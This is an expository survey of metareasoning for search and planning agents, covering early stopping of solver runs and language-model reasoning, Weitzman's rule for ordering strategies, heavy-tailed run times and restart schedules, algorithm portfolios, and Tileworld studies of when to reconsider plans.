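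A sign could look good in such data merely by picking out the hard puzzles, so Pendharkar compared successful and failed runs on the same puzzle. Only 30 to 40 puzzles per program had enough runs of both kinds. The sign fixed in advance was the number of separate coloured patches in the grid at the halfway point, and runs with more patches were more likely to fail. On puzzles held back for testing, this count correctly ranked a successful run against a failed run on the same puzzle 76.5% of the time. A sign chosen on one program's runs did about as well on the other's, at 75 to 76%.

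Pendharkar measured thirteen properties of each grid, but combining them all gave 75.6%, no better than the single count. Nearly all the properties reflected how cluttered the grid was, so an agent that treated them as thirteen independent warnings would become far too sure that the search would fail.

Pendharkar then calculated what would have happened if beam search had stopped runs that had too many objects at the halfway point. A cautious threshold would have saved 14.6% of the computation without losing a solution. A stricter one would have saved 33.6% and lost 1.1% of the solutions, and the strictest would have saved 44.8% and lost 4.8%. On the second set, the strictest threshold would have stopped 5,057 of the 11,200 runs and lost 13 of the 270 successful ones. Stopping the same number at random would have lost about 122.

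For depth-first search, most of the saving came from a much simpler sign, which was whether the program took a first step at all. In about two thirds of its runs on the second set it never did, apparently because no transformation in its library produced a valid new grid. Raising the budget from 32 to 512 positions did not change how often this happened. Stopping these runs would have saved 65.3% of the computation without losing any solutions. Using the object count as well would have saved about 10 percentage points more but lost roughly 3 to 5% of solutions, and it beat random stopping at only 42% of thresholds. The object count was weaker here because the hopeless runs had already been removed and the remaining ones were borderline. The set had only 87 successes, so losing just three of them is a 3.4% loss.

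These savings were calculated afterward, when the number of solutions lost at each threshold was already known. The calculation also used the halfway point of the best path in a finished run. During a run, it is not yet known which path will be best or how long it will be, so a solver would have to use a rougher version of the sign. Pendharkar estimated the computation from each program's settings because the records did not include the actual number of steps.

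When Pendharkar simulated using the freed computation for further attempts at unsolved puzzles, the number solved rose by only 0.2 on average across budgets. Using it at random lowered the number by 1.0, but at the one budget where using the sign gained two solutions, the random version also gained two. Stopping a run that will fail is only as useful as the best other use of the effort, and neither program had many puzzles left that more attempts would solve.

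### Stopping a language model's reasoning

Many language models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Longer reasoning often improves the answer, but a model may continue for pages after it has everything it needs. Here too, one must decide whether to continue or stop, using the text so far as evidence.

An earlier approach trained the model to make this choice. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths based the reward on the value of computation, which they measured as how much the reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for length. The trained models wrote 20 to 37% less text and performed about as well. Much of the later work leaves the model unchanged and makes the choice during each run.

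Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, divide these methods into three parts. A checkpoint is a place in the text where the method checks whether to stop, such as the end of a paragraph or the word "wait". A verifier then estimates whether the reasoning so far is enough to answer from. A stopping rule turns that estimate into a decision, for example by stopping if the verifier's score is above 0.95. To stop, the method inserts a marker that ends the reasoning, and the model writes its answer.

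Verifiers differ in what they examine and how much computation they need. Some use a small trained detector to read the model's internal activity, which adds little computation. Others measure the model's confidence in its next words or in a trial answer, or compare several trial answers. Trial answers take little computation when the answer is a number. When the answer is a computer program, each trial takes around 600 tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes, and checking may use as much computation as stopping early saves.

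Nguyen and colleagues tested ten methods on five open models with roughly 4 to 20 billion parameters, using eight sets of questions. They recorded each model's full reasoning once and replayed it, so all the methods faced the same text. They compared the methods with a hindsight policy, which knows the correct answer and picks the smallest reasoning budget that produces it. Their efficiency score multiplies two ratios. The first is the method's accuracy gain over answering without reasoning, divided by the hindsight policy's gain. The second is the hindsight policy's token use divided by the method's. The best possible score is 1. The table gives some of the results for mathematics and science.

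| Method | gpt-oss-20b accuracy | gpt-oss-20b efficiency | Qwen3.5-4B accuracy | Qwen3.5-4B efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight policy | 89.4% | – | 86.5% | – |
| Full reasoning | 82.4% | – | 80.2% | – |
| Statistical early exit (uncertainty in the text) | 82.4% | 0.19 | 80.2% | 0.15 |
| PUMA (repetition, checked by a trial answer) | 79.9% | 0.28 | 65.1% | 0.11 |
| DEER (confident trial answer) | 77.3% | 0.38 | 68.6% | 0.22 |
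| TERMINATOR (trained detector) | 45.0% | 0.09 | 57.2% | 0.08 |
| No reasoning | 38.1% | – | 46.9% | – |

The method that kept full accuracy rarely saved much, and the methods that saved more lost several points of accuracy. No method was best in every case. Results were worse outside mathematics and science. On programming problems, the best efficiency score stayed below 0.15 for every model but one. On questions that test for factual errors, DEER lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score to 46.5%, below the 52.4% the model scored with no reasoning.

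The hindsight policy probably overstates how much better a real method could do. It counts a question as solved if any of the budgets leads to the right answer, and one of the factual sets has only two possible answers per question. A model that guessed afresh at each budget would soon be right by chance. This may explain part of the rise from 54.0% to 73.0% for one model on the factual questions.

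Most failures came from stopping too early. A method can also stop too late, after the model has abandoned a correct answer, or have to choose among answers that keep alternating between right and wrong. Nguyen and colleagues stopped runs at random points and drew eight answers at each to check whether further reasoning makes answers worse. Accuracy usually rose with more reasoning. Where it fell, the drop exceeded what chance variation would explain by an average of only about 1.2 percentage points. Further reasoning therefore sometimes does harm, but much less often than stopping early does.

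A forced stop does not always end the reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B kept reasoning in its answer in nearly half of the earliest stops, while gpt-oss-20b almost never did. The researchers detected this mainly by searching for words such as "hmm" and "actually", which can also appear in a finished answer.

### Settled answers and hopeless searches

An agent may stop searching because its answer won't change or because it will never find a good one. It has to predict these separately. For example, a student who has checked a sum three times can hand it in, but one who has tried every method they know without success should move on and say they couldn't solve the problem. Testing whether an answer has settled won't help the second student, whose answer may never settle.

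Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, study the first kind of stop. They interrupted models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer. On average across their tasks, one small model, Qwen3-4B, changed its answer in only 32% of cases and wrote another 760 tokens after its last change. They then trained a detector to predict from the model's internal activity whether the current answer would match the final one. Stopping when the detector predicted a match saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by around 2%.

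The average covers large differences between tasks. When the model had to choose a software tool, its answer stayed the same from start to finish in 98% of cases. On mathematics problems with numerical answers, it did so in only 19%. Many of the changes were brief, but smoothing these out raised the figure only to 24%. Reasoning that looks unnecessary on average is often needed for hard problems.

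The detector also learns to predict whether an answer is final, not whether it is right. If the model would finish with the same wrong answer anyway, the detector is correct to signal a stop. Stopping then saves effort and is no less accurate than letting the model finish, but the signal is no reason to trust the answer.

*GLOBE* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to detecting failure. Its method first asks the model for trial answers and stops if the model is confident enough. Later it represents each passage of reasoning as a point on a sphere, with similar meanings close together, and tracks the path between points. If the path keeps turning back and has covered little net distance, the reasoning is going in circles and the method stops it. On two models and five kinds of task, this cut the output by 49.7% and the running time by 51.0%. The average score was 80.6%,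 against 80.0% with full reasoning. But the method still produces an answer whether the model was circling because it had finished or because it was stuck.

To conclude that a search will find no acceptable answer, a program needs an upper limit on what the rest of the search could achieve. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives one for programs in which a language model proposes reasoning steps and a second model scores them. Each step scores at most 1, and a solution's score is the product of its steps' scores, so adding a step can never raise it. If the threshold for acceptance is 0.3 and a branch begins with two steps that score 0.5 each, its score is already 0.25, and no further steps can raise it to the threshold. The program can give up once every open branch has fallen below the threshold.

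This stopping rule works like the rules that let a chess program skip replies that can't change its move. Its conclusion is certain, but it seldom applies, because one promising branch is enough to keep the search going. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it ended only about 5% of searches. Kim and colleagues therefore added a looser version that ignores branches whose first step scored badly. Such branches rarely recover, but they can, so this version predicts the outcome without guaranteeing it.

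Giving up matters most for the slowest searches. A program that stops only when it finds a good answer will use its whole budget on every problem it can't solve. Adding the test for failure to a system that already stopped on success shortened the waiting time of the slowest 1% of requests by a factor of 1.08. The complete system, which also reassigned the freed computing power, scored 74.8% and 87.6% on the 500 problems with two different models, compared with 75.3% and 88.3% for plain tree search. On a second set of only 40 problems, one model's score fell from 72.5% to 65.0%, a difference of about three problems.

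Even the certain version guarantees only scores, not correctness. If the scoring model gives a low score to a correct but unusual step, the program will abandon a branch that leads to the right answer. Of the signs in this section, the depth-first ARC solver's failure to take a first step comes closest to showing that the method itself can't succeed. The ten methods in the audit by Nguyen and colleagues all end in an answer, so when none of the model's answers would be right, they can save effort but do not report failure.

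### Why the forecasts go wrong

A sign learned on one class of problems can mislead on another, even if it still appears in the same share of doomed runs and the same share of successful ones. Suppose the warning sign still appears in 80% of doomed runs and 10% of successful ones, but the agent has moved to easier problems, 90% of which it can solve. A run that shows the sign now has a 53% chance of success, so the agent should continue. A predictor that had learned to output 11% whenever the sign appeared would make the agent abandon searches worth continuing.

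Often the sign changes as well. In the ten extra Latin square puzzles, some features recurred, but the learned rules differed from puzzle to puzzle. TERMINATOR's training used mathematics problems, and its results on mathematics and science still varied widely between models. With R1-Qwen3-8B, it scored 28.6%, slightly below the score without reasoning and far below the 74.9% with full reasoning. Datta and colleagues had more success with a single detector for several kinds of task, which did about as well as separate detectors. But its training included examples of every kind of task in the test, so the result doesn't show that it would work on a new kind.

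Stopping runs before their outcome is known also makes training data misleading. In the steady-hazard maze search, after five hours without success there is still a 38% chance that the method can work. If the agent records every run stopped then as a failure, it will learn to associate slow progress with failure more strongly than it should. Leaving these runs out doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining successes will mostly be quick ones. The agent should instead record that the run lasted five hours without success. In the notation of the previous section, the probability that a run lasts t hours without success is p₀e^(−ht) + 1 − p₀, and the agent can fit p₀ and h to stopped and finished runs together.

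Letting every run finish avoids the difficulty but can take a long time. Horvitz and colleagues needed about five days of computing for each of their ten extra puzzles. An agent that stops runs when it sees a warning sign gets no feedback on whether the sign is still reliable.

One remedy is to continue a few of these runs, chosen at random. In the original example, continuing after the warning loses 3.9 points on average. An agent that continued one time in twenty would lose about 0.2 points per warning, and after 2,000 warnings it would have 100 outcomes to check its 11% estimate against. The loss is about 0.09 points per run, a twentieth of the 1.75 points that the sign was worth.

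A confident wrong answer is harder to guard against, because the agent lacks the low confidence that should prompt it to continue. Peng and colleagues measure confidence as the probability the model gives to its own words, which can be high when the answer is false. They found that trial answers late in a run were less often both confident and correct, so their method stops asking for them once the reasoning has backtracked often enough. On one set of school mathematics problems, stopping early corrected 29.8% of the answers that full reasoning got wrong and made wrong 0.94% of those it got right. Since full reasoning was right about 97% of the time, each effect changed about one answer in a hundred, and the two nearly cancelled.

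A check from outside the model can catch errors that the model's confidence doesn't reveal. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) runs separate programs that check the reasoning as the model writes it, such as whether each move in a maze is legal. When a check fails, the system sends the model a description of the error and makes it resume from that point. After five failed corrections it returns "No solution". That limit only caps the number of attempts, so a model that reaches it might have succeeded on the sixth. The system also relies on a language model to extract the moves from the text, and it can check only what someone has written as a rule. For many questions, unlike mazes, nobody has a quick way to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

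## Dividing effort among several strategies

An agent that gives up on one search strategy often has others to try. The chess player can analyse a different sacrifice, and the agent in the maze can look for routes another way. The agent has to decide which strategy to try first, and whether to finish one before starting the next.

### Which strategy to try first

Suppose strategy A costs 20 points and has a 50% chance of finding a plan worth 100. Strategy B costs 15 points and has a 20% chance of finding a plan worth 200. A strategy that fails finds nothing. The agent can try either or both, one after the other, and keeps the better plan. The agent should start with B, even though A is more likely to succeed and has a higher expected net gain on its own (30 points, compared with 25 for B).

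An agent that starts with B can stop if B succeeds, because A can't beat 200 points. If B fails, the agent goes on to A, which is worth 30. The expected net gain is −15 + 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 30, or 49 points. An agent that starts with A should go on to B whether or not A succeeds. If A fails, B is worth 25. If A succeeds, B has a 20% chance of adding another 100 points, which is worth 20 and uses 15. The expected net gain is −20 + 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × 25, or 45 points. Both orders always end with the same plan. Starting with B is better only because one time in five the agent saves the 20 points that A would have used.

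Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found a general rule for such choices. It gives each strategy a reservation value, which is the assured payoff at which trying the strategy just breaks even. An agent that already holds a plan worth z gains from a strategy only if the result x is better than z. The reservation value is therefore the z that solves

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

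where c is the cost of the strategy and E is the average over its possible results. For a strategy that pays R with probability p and otherwise nothing, this becomes c = p(R − z), so z = R − c/p. For A, z is 100 − 20/0.5, or 60. For B, it is 200 − 15/0.2, or 125. The agent should always try the remaining strategy with the highest reservation value, and stop once its best plan is worth more than the reservation values of all the strategies it has not tried. A job seeker's reservation wage is the same quantity when all employers look alike.

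Each strategy's reservation value depends only on that strategy, so an agent with 100 strategies can rank them with 100 short calculations. Working backwards through every possible set of untried strategies would take more than 10³⁰ calculations. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes a way to check the result. Kleinberg and colleagues discovered this method almost forty years after Weitzman. If we cap each strategy's payoff at its reservation value and ignore the costs, the expected value of the highest capped payoff equals the expected net gain of the best policy. In this example, that is 0.2 × 125 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 60 = 49, as before.

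Payoffs below the reservation value don't affect the order. Suppose A found a 50-point plan whenever it missed the 100-point one. A alone would then be worth 55 points, more than twice as much as B, but its reservation value would still be 60 and the agent should still start with B. Weitzman explains that the only reason to try a strategy now instead of later is the chance that it will end the search, and a mediocre result won't do that. In his example, a research department chooses between two technologies. One costs less to develop, takes half as long and has a much higher average payoff, but the department should start with the other, which has a one-in-five chance of a very large saving. Starting with that one is only slightly better, at 56.3 against 55.9.

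If every strategy has the same payoff, as when any valid proof will do, the rule ranks strategies by their chance of success per unit of effort. A method with a 30% chance of success in ten minutes should come before one with a 60% chance in half an hour. People looking for a lost object can use the same rule to decide where to look first.

### What the ordering assumes

Weitzman's rule is optimal only under strict assumptions. The agent knows the cost and payoff odds of each strategy, and the result of one carries no information about the others. It tries one strategy at a time and pays the full cost of each one it tries. It can try as many as it likes and return to any earlier plan, but it uses only one plan in the end. It can't use a strategy's plan without trying that strategy first, and it cares only about the average net payoff.

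An agent with time for only one strategy should choose A, since 30 is more than 25. Weitzman notes that the rule does not determine which strategies to pick when the agent can try only some of them, although it gives the right order for those it picks.

The best order can also reverse when strategies are related. Suppose B can succeed only on problems where A succeeds too. Each strategy still has the same overall chance of success, so the reservation values remain 60 and 125. But if A fails, the agent knows that B would fail too and can save the 15 points that trying B would take. Starting with A brings 42.5 points on average, and starting with B brings 39. Weitzman expected that strategies that reveal something about others should be tried earlier, but he saw no simple rule for ordering them. Results surveyed by Beyhaghi and Cai support him. When the agent tries to minimise its total cost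 and has to learn the connections from past cases, the number of cases it needs to get near the best policy can grow exponentially with the number of strategies.

Reservation values also assume that an agent must examine an option before taking it, but a chess player can play a move without analysing it. When examination is optional, finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of options grows. Hay and colleagues found a case in which no fixed score for each option gives the right order of computations. This was possible because their agent could take an option without examining it. If it had to examine an option first, reservation values would have given the right order. Beyhaghi and Cai report that an agent can still get at least 80% of the best possible expected payoff if it decides at the start which options it would examine before taking them.

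The agent may also be able to drop a strategy halfway through. Weitzman thought this would be very hard to model, but Kleinberg and colleagues later solved a version in which each strategy has several stages, and each stage has its own cost and reveals some new information. The agent recalculates a strategy's reservation value after every stage and always continues with the strategy whose value is highest.

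When a strategy's cost is uncertain but unrelated to anything else, the agent can use the average cost in Weitzman's formula. For some search programs, however, a few enormous runs make the average far higher than the typical cost.

### How one early choice can trap a run

A program that makes some of its choices at random might finish in one step on half of its runs and take a million steps on the rest, for an average of about 500,000. If the agent instead stops each run after one step and starts again with new random choices, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so the expected total falls to two steps. The agent gives up only on the current run, whereas in the maze search with a steady hazard rate it gave up on the whole strategy.

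Real solvers can behave like this because they build a solution one choice at a time and undo recent choices when they get stuck, which is called backtracking. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, explain this intuitively with a scheduling problem in which a few critical tasks may be hard to place and the rest are easy once those are settled. A solver that happens to begin with the critical tasks finishes quickly. One that begins badly keeps revising its recent choices instead of the early mistake, so it may work through an exponential number of arrangements of the easy tasks, none of which leaves a way to place the critical ones.

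Gomes and colleagues ran one solver 10,000 times on the same partly filled 11-by-11 Latin square. Half of the runs finished with at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000. On a school timetable, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, while 5% had not finished after a million. A normal distribution fitted to the typical runs would make such long runs practically impossible.

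These run times have heavy tails. For long times x, the chance that a run lasts longer than x is roughly

P(X > x) ≈ Cx^(−α)

where C is a constant and α is between 0 and 2. If α is 0.5, making x a hundred times larger makes the chance only ten times smaller. When α is 1 or less, the average of the distribution is infinite, so the average of a sample never settles down, because sooner or later a run comes along that outweighs all the earlier ones together. Gomes and colleagues estimated α at between 0.10 and 0.67 for eight combinations of problem and solver. A real search tree is finite, so the true average is finite too, but the tree is usually too large for this to make a practical difference.

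They found no heavy tails on some easy problems, on problems without a solution, or with a solver that starts with a complete assignment and repeatedly changes small parts of it. When a problem has no solution, the solver has to rule out the whole tree, so no run can finish early by luck. If the solver always restarted at a fixed point before then, it would never finish.

### What restarts gained

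In the earlier paper *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*, Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998) added random choices to two of the fastest solvers of the time. When a solver ranked several choices as equal or nearly equal, it now picked one at random. They also set a cutoff on the number of backtracks, after which the solver restarted. The table compares the original solvers' times with the average times of the randomized versions.

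| Problem | Original solver | Random choices and restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics plan | 108 minutes | 95 seconds |
| Adding circuit with 32 gates | More than 24 hours | 165 seconds |
| Adding circuit with 31 gates | More than 24 hours | 17 minutes |
| Tournament for 14 teams | 411 seconds | 250 seconds |
| Tournament for 16 teams | More than 24 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Tournament for 18 teams | More than 48 hours | About 22 hours |
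| Stacking blocks | 30 minutes | 23 minutes |

The block-stacking problem showed no sign of heavy tails, which explains why restarts helped so little there. The other times in the table somewhat understate the computing needed, because they leave out the trial and error Gomes and colleagues used to find good cutoffs. On the logistics problem, the right cutoff was surprisingly low.

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Share of runs that succeed | Average total backtracks |
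|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | More than 300,000 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 16,000 | 14% | 107,611 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

With the best cutoff, more than 99% of runs fail, but each failure uses only 16 backtracks. An agent that chose the setting with the highest success rate per run would pick the last row, which takes about 165 times as much work. A cutoff that is too low is also inefficient, since reducing it from 16 to 4 multiplies the work by almost 80.

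### Restarting with unknown run times

An agent that meets a problem for the first time doesn't have such a table. In 1993 Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman published a schedule of cutoffs that requires no knowledge of the run times:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Whenever the agent has completed two runs of the same length, it makes a run twice as long. The first 15 runs include eight of one step, four of two, two of four and one of eight, so the agent takes eight steps in total at each length. It can't waste much time on runs that are too long, and it keeps returning to short runs in case the earlier ones were unlucky.

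If the best strategy for an agent that knows the distribution of run times needs ℓ steps on average, this schedule is guaranteed to average at most a constant multiple of ℓ log ℓ steps. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) estimates ℓ to within a constant factor by dividing each possible cutoff by the chance that a run finishes within it and taking the smallest result. For the logistics problem, the estimate is 16/0.009, or about 1,780 backtracks, close to the measured 1,861.

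The logarithm arises because the agent doesn't know the right cutoff. If the best cutoff is 1,024 steps, an agent that has worked its way up to that length has divided its effort equally among 11 lengths, so only an eleventh went to the right one. On the logistics problem, a rough calculation from the success rates above suggests that the schedule would take about 6,000 backtracks, roughly three times as many as with the best cutoff but far fewer than with a badly chosen one. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which applies restarts to programs that plan robot movements, recounts that no schedule can avoid the logarithm for every distribution. A random schedule can achieve the same logarithmic factor if the agent picks a new length t for each run with a probability proportional to 1/t².

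The schedule can also show that a problem has no solution, because its longest runs keep growing until one is long enough to search the whole tree.

### When restarting does harm

A restart throws away the work of the current run. If a method takes exactly ten hours, an agent that restarts it every nine hours will never finish.

Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, works out when restarts help. Let q be the chance that a run finishes within the cutoff t, and let m be the average length of the runs that do. The average total time with restarts is

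t(1 − q)/q + m

Suppose a run is equally likely to take any time up to ten hours, and so takes five on average. With a cutoff of five hours, half of the runs finish (q = 0.5), and those take 2.5 hours on average (m = 2.5), so the average total rises to 7.5 hours. Restarting hurts here because the hazard rate rises as a run goes on, and a restart returns it to its lowest point. With a steady hazard rate, restarts make no difference. They help when a run that has already lasted a long time is likely to last much longer still. Wörz and Lorenz proved that restarts help whenever run times are long-tailed, meaning that the probability of a run continuing for any given further period approaches 1 the longer it has lasted.

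If the median run time is less than half the average, restarting any run that reaches the median is faster on average than letting runs finish. Each run then has a 50% chance of success, so the agent needs two runs on average, and none lasts longer than the median.

The test has to use repeated runs on the same problem. In the earlier example, where half the mazes were easy and half were hard, the median run time across all the mazes is far below the average. But within any one maze the hazard rate is constant, so restarting gains nothing. An agent that is slow because its maze is hard will face the same maze after restarting. Gomes and colleagues therefore ran their solvers thousands of times on single problems.

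Even where restarts help, they may help only a little. In *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT*, Lorenz and Nickerl (2019) studied ProbSAT, a leading solver for random logic formulas, which changes a complete assignment step by step. They ran it 300 times on each of 1,632 formulas. Restarting at the best cutoff for each formula would have made it 1.39 times as fast on average. This probably overstates the gain, since they chose the cutoffs and measured the gain on the same runs. When a learned model predicted the cutoffs for new formulas, the solver was 1.06 times as fast overall and more than 1.21 times as fast on hard formulas. This was still better than using the Luby schedule or no restarts.

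### Running strategies side by side

An agent can also switch between several strategies instead of committing to one. If a strategy needs T steps and gets a share w of the agent's effort, it finishes after the agent has taken about T/w steps in total. For example, a strategy that gets a tenth of the effort takes about ten times as long as it would alone.

Suppose the agent has two methods for finding a route through a maze. One method takes one minute and the other takes 100, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it picks one at random and stays with it, it needs 50.5 minutes on average. If it divides its time equally between them, it needs at most two. But if both methods always took ten hours, dividing its time would nearly double the wait. Like restarting, dividing time helps only when run times vary a great deal.

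In 1973 Leonid Levin extended the idea to every possible program. His universal search runs them all side by side and checks each output until one solves the problem. Each program is a string of bits, and a program with L bits gets a 2^(−L) share of the effort. No program is the beginning of another, which ensures that the shares add up to no more than 1. The agent can divide the effort this way by working in rounds. In round k, it starts every program of at most k bits from the beginning and runs it for 2^(k − L) steps. A three-bit program that needs eight steps would finish in round six.

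If some program of L bits can find and check a solution in T steps, the rule for shares guarantees that universal search will find one within a constant multiple of 2^L × T steps. The factor 2^L depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. So if a fast method exists for a class of problems, universal search is also fast on that class, apart from a constant factor, even if nobody has discovered the method. Universal search needs a quick way to check answers, and it runs forever if no answer exists.

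The constant makes the method useless in practice. For a 100-bit program, about as long as a twelve-letter word, the constant is about 10³⁰. Even if the program needed only one step, universal search would take 40 trillion years to find the answer on a machine that runs a billion steps a second. The guarantee is about what happens as problems grow, and the problems would have to be impractically large. If a 1,000-bit program can solve a problem of size n in n² steps, universal search overtakes a method that tries all 2ⁿ possible answers only when n reaches about 1,020, and by then both need more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

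### Portfolios

Nearly all of universal search's effort goes to programs that no one would expect to work. An agent with some experience can instead divide its effort among a few strategies that have worked before, a set that computer scientists call an algorithm portfolio. If it divides its effort equally among ten strategies, it takes at most ten times as long as the fastest one would alone, compared with 2^L times as long for universal search, where L is the program's length in bits.

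A portfolio is useful because different solvers do well on different problems. Tuero and Buro (2021), in *Bayes DistNet*, note that for many kinds of logic and constraint problems, no single solver is always best. Some portfolio programs, such as SATzilla, use a problem's features to predict how long each solver will take, and choose accordingly. SATzilla won three gold medals in the 2007 competition for solvers of logical formulas.

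Choosing one solver is risky when a wrong choice is very slow. In the maze example, suppose the agent can predict the faster method correctly 90% of the time. Running only the predicted method takes an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 minutes, while ignoring the prediction and splitting time equally between both methods takes only two. The best plan uses the prediction to decide how to divide the time. If the agent gives the predicted method three quarters of its time, it finishes in 1.33 minutes when the prediction is right and 4 minutes when it is wrong, or 1.6 on average. In general, when exactly one strategy is fast, each strategy's share should be proportional to the square root of its probability of being the fast one, so a strategy that is nine times as likely to be fast should get three times the effort.

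Two solvers with the same average run time may differ greatly in how often they finish quickly, so predicting the average is not enough to choose well between them. Tuero and Buro therefore trained a neural network to predict the whole distribution of run times on a new problem. It did better than the previous leading model when trained on few runs, and it could also learn from runs stopped early.

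A portfolio can consist of copies of one program with different random choices. On the school timetable, a single run has a 20% chance of being unfinished after 1,000 backtracks and a 5% chance after a million. If the agent runs five copies side by side, the chance that none has finished after 5,000 backtracks in total is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Restarting one copy every 1,000 backtracks gives the same chance and finishes sooner on average, because the agent may not need all five runs. However, running copies side by side doesn't require the agent to pick a cutoff.

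Running copies of a program on separate machines can speed it up by more than the number of machines. The program that needs one step half the time and a million steps otherwise takes about 500,000 steps on average. With ten machines, the chance that none finishes in one step is 1 in 1,024, so the average wait falls to about 980 steps, which is more than 500 times as fast. Gomes and colleagues attribute similar speedups in practice to the unusually large number of short runs. But a single machine that restarts after every step needs only two steps on average, so most of the gain comes from avoiding the long runs, which the agent could do without extra machines.

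Portfolios can also spread the risk of a bad cutoff. The parallel version of the logic solver that Lorenz and Nickerl studied, which won its category in a 2014 solver competition, includes one process that restarts every 10 million steps and another every 100 million, whatever the formula. Lorenz and Nickerl found that both cutoffs did worse than those they calculated for each formula from its distribution of run times. For some formulas the fixed cutoffs were too low by several orders of magnitude, and adding a second process with a similar cutoff gives little protection against such a large error.

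## Planning against a clock with an inexact model

The mazes and logic puzzles in the previous section stay the same however long a solver runs, so a late answer is as correct as an early one. In many other settings the problem changes during the search, so a plan that was right when the search began may be wrong when it ends. This can happen even if the agent observes the entire current state, because it cannot observe future states.

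### When to reconsider a plan

Kinny and Georgeff studied this problem in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack and Ringuette described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). Holes open and close at random, and the agent scores by reaching a hole while it is open. Simari and Parsons describe the simplified rules in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*. The agent knows the whole current state of the grid without using any resources to observe it, but it doesn't know which holes will open or close next. It plans a correct route to one hole at a time, and the grid keeps changing while the agent plans.

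The agents differed in how often they reconsidered their plans. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before making another, while a cautious one reconsiders after every step. Kinny and Georgeff found that committing to a plan could be effective, and that an agent's score depended on how often it reconsidered and how fast the grid changed.

A simple calculation shows how the two interact. Suppose the nearest hole is always ten steps away, each step takes a second, and an open hole has the same chance of closing each second. A bold agent walks all ten steps even if the hole closes on the way. A cautious agent reviews its plan after each of the first nine steps and switches to another hole if its target has closed. The table gives the average number of holes each agent reaches in 1,000 seconds.

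| Agent | Holes stay open 100 seconds on average | Holes stay open 20 seconds on average |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90 | 61 |
| Cautious, 0.1 seconds per review | 86 | 67 |
| Cautious, 0.5 seconds per review | 64 | 45 |

The bold agent does better in the slow world whether reviews are quick or slow. In the fast world, the cautious agent does better if reviews are quick, and the bold agent does better if they are slow. The calculation leaves out new holes that open near the agent, which would make reviews more valuable.

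In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated and extended the experiment in a version of Tileworld where agents also had to manage fuel and could build stockpiles. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 long runs of each combination. The most committed agent outscored the least committed one at every speed, but the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest or the fastest. Scores varied widely in the slowest world because an agent could sometimes complete every task regardless of how committed it was. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly every task.

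Commitment helped most at intermediate rates of change. Pollack explains that faster change gives the agent more options to consider and less time to consider them, so ignoring most of them saves more time. But faster change also makes each missed opportunity more serious, because the agent completes a smaller share of its tasks. Like the slow reviewer in the table, her least committed agent never came out ahead, possibly because it stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

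An agent can also decide during the run whether to reconsider its plan. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge built an agent that uses Russell and Wefald's account of the value of computation to compare the estimated value of deliberating with that of taking the next step in its plan. It outperformed agents with fixed policies in Tileworld. However, Schut and Wooldridge gave it the probabilities of the various changes, which an agent in an unfamiliar world would first have to learn.

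Simari and Parsons asked how far such agents fall short of the best possible play, which is hard to calculate even with perfect sight. An n × n grid has n² positions for the agent and 2^(n²) arrangements of holes, so a 4 × 4 grid has about a million states and a 10 × 10 grid about 10³². They therefore solved simplified problems, such as one in which the agent considers only the few closest holes. Agents that followed these solutions did better than agents that committed to plans on a 7 × 7 grid, but worse on a 20 × 20 grid.

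### Choosing between thinking and acting

A Tileworld agent can stand still while it plans, but a drone has to work against gravity to avoid falling. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) therefore treats thinking as an action. At each step the agent either takes the action given by its current plan or thinks for one cycle, and either choice can carry a penalty and change the agent's position.

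Lin proves that finding the best mixture of thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than solving the original planning problem with the agent's own planner. But finding that mixture may require running the planner to the end, and by then the agent has already done the thinking it was deciding whether to do. Lin therefore approximates the value of thinking from the planner's recent progress.

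The planner simulates many journeys to the goal and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the expected cost of each action, including everything that follows it. The bounds move closer together as the planner runs. If the agent interrupts it, the planner returns the action with the lowest upper bound. Under a condition on the initial bounds, the resulting plan costs no more on average than that upper bound.

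To decide whether to continue, the agent looks at how far each upper bound fell during the last cycle of thinking. It assumes the next fall is equally likely to be any amount between zero and that one. In the better of Lin's two versions, it also assumes that every bound will fall by the same fraction of its last fall, so if one falls half as far as last time, the others do too.

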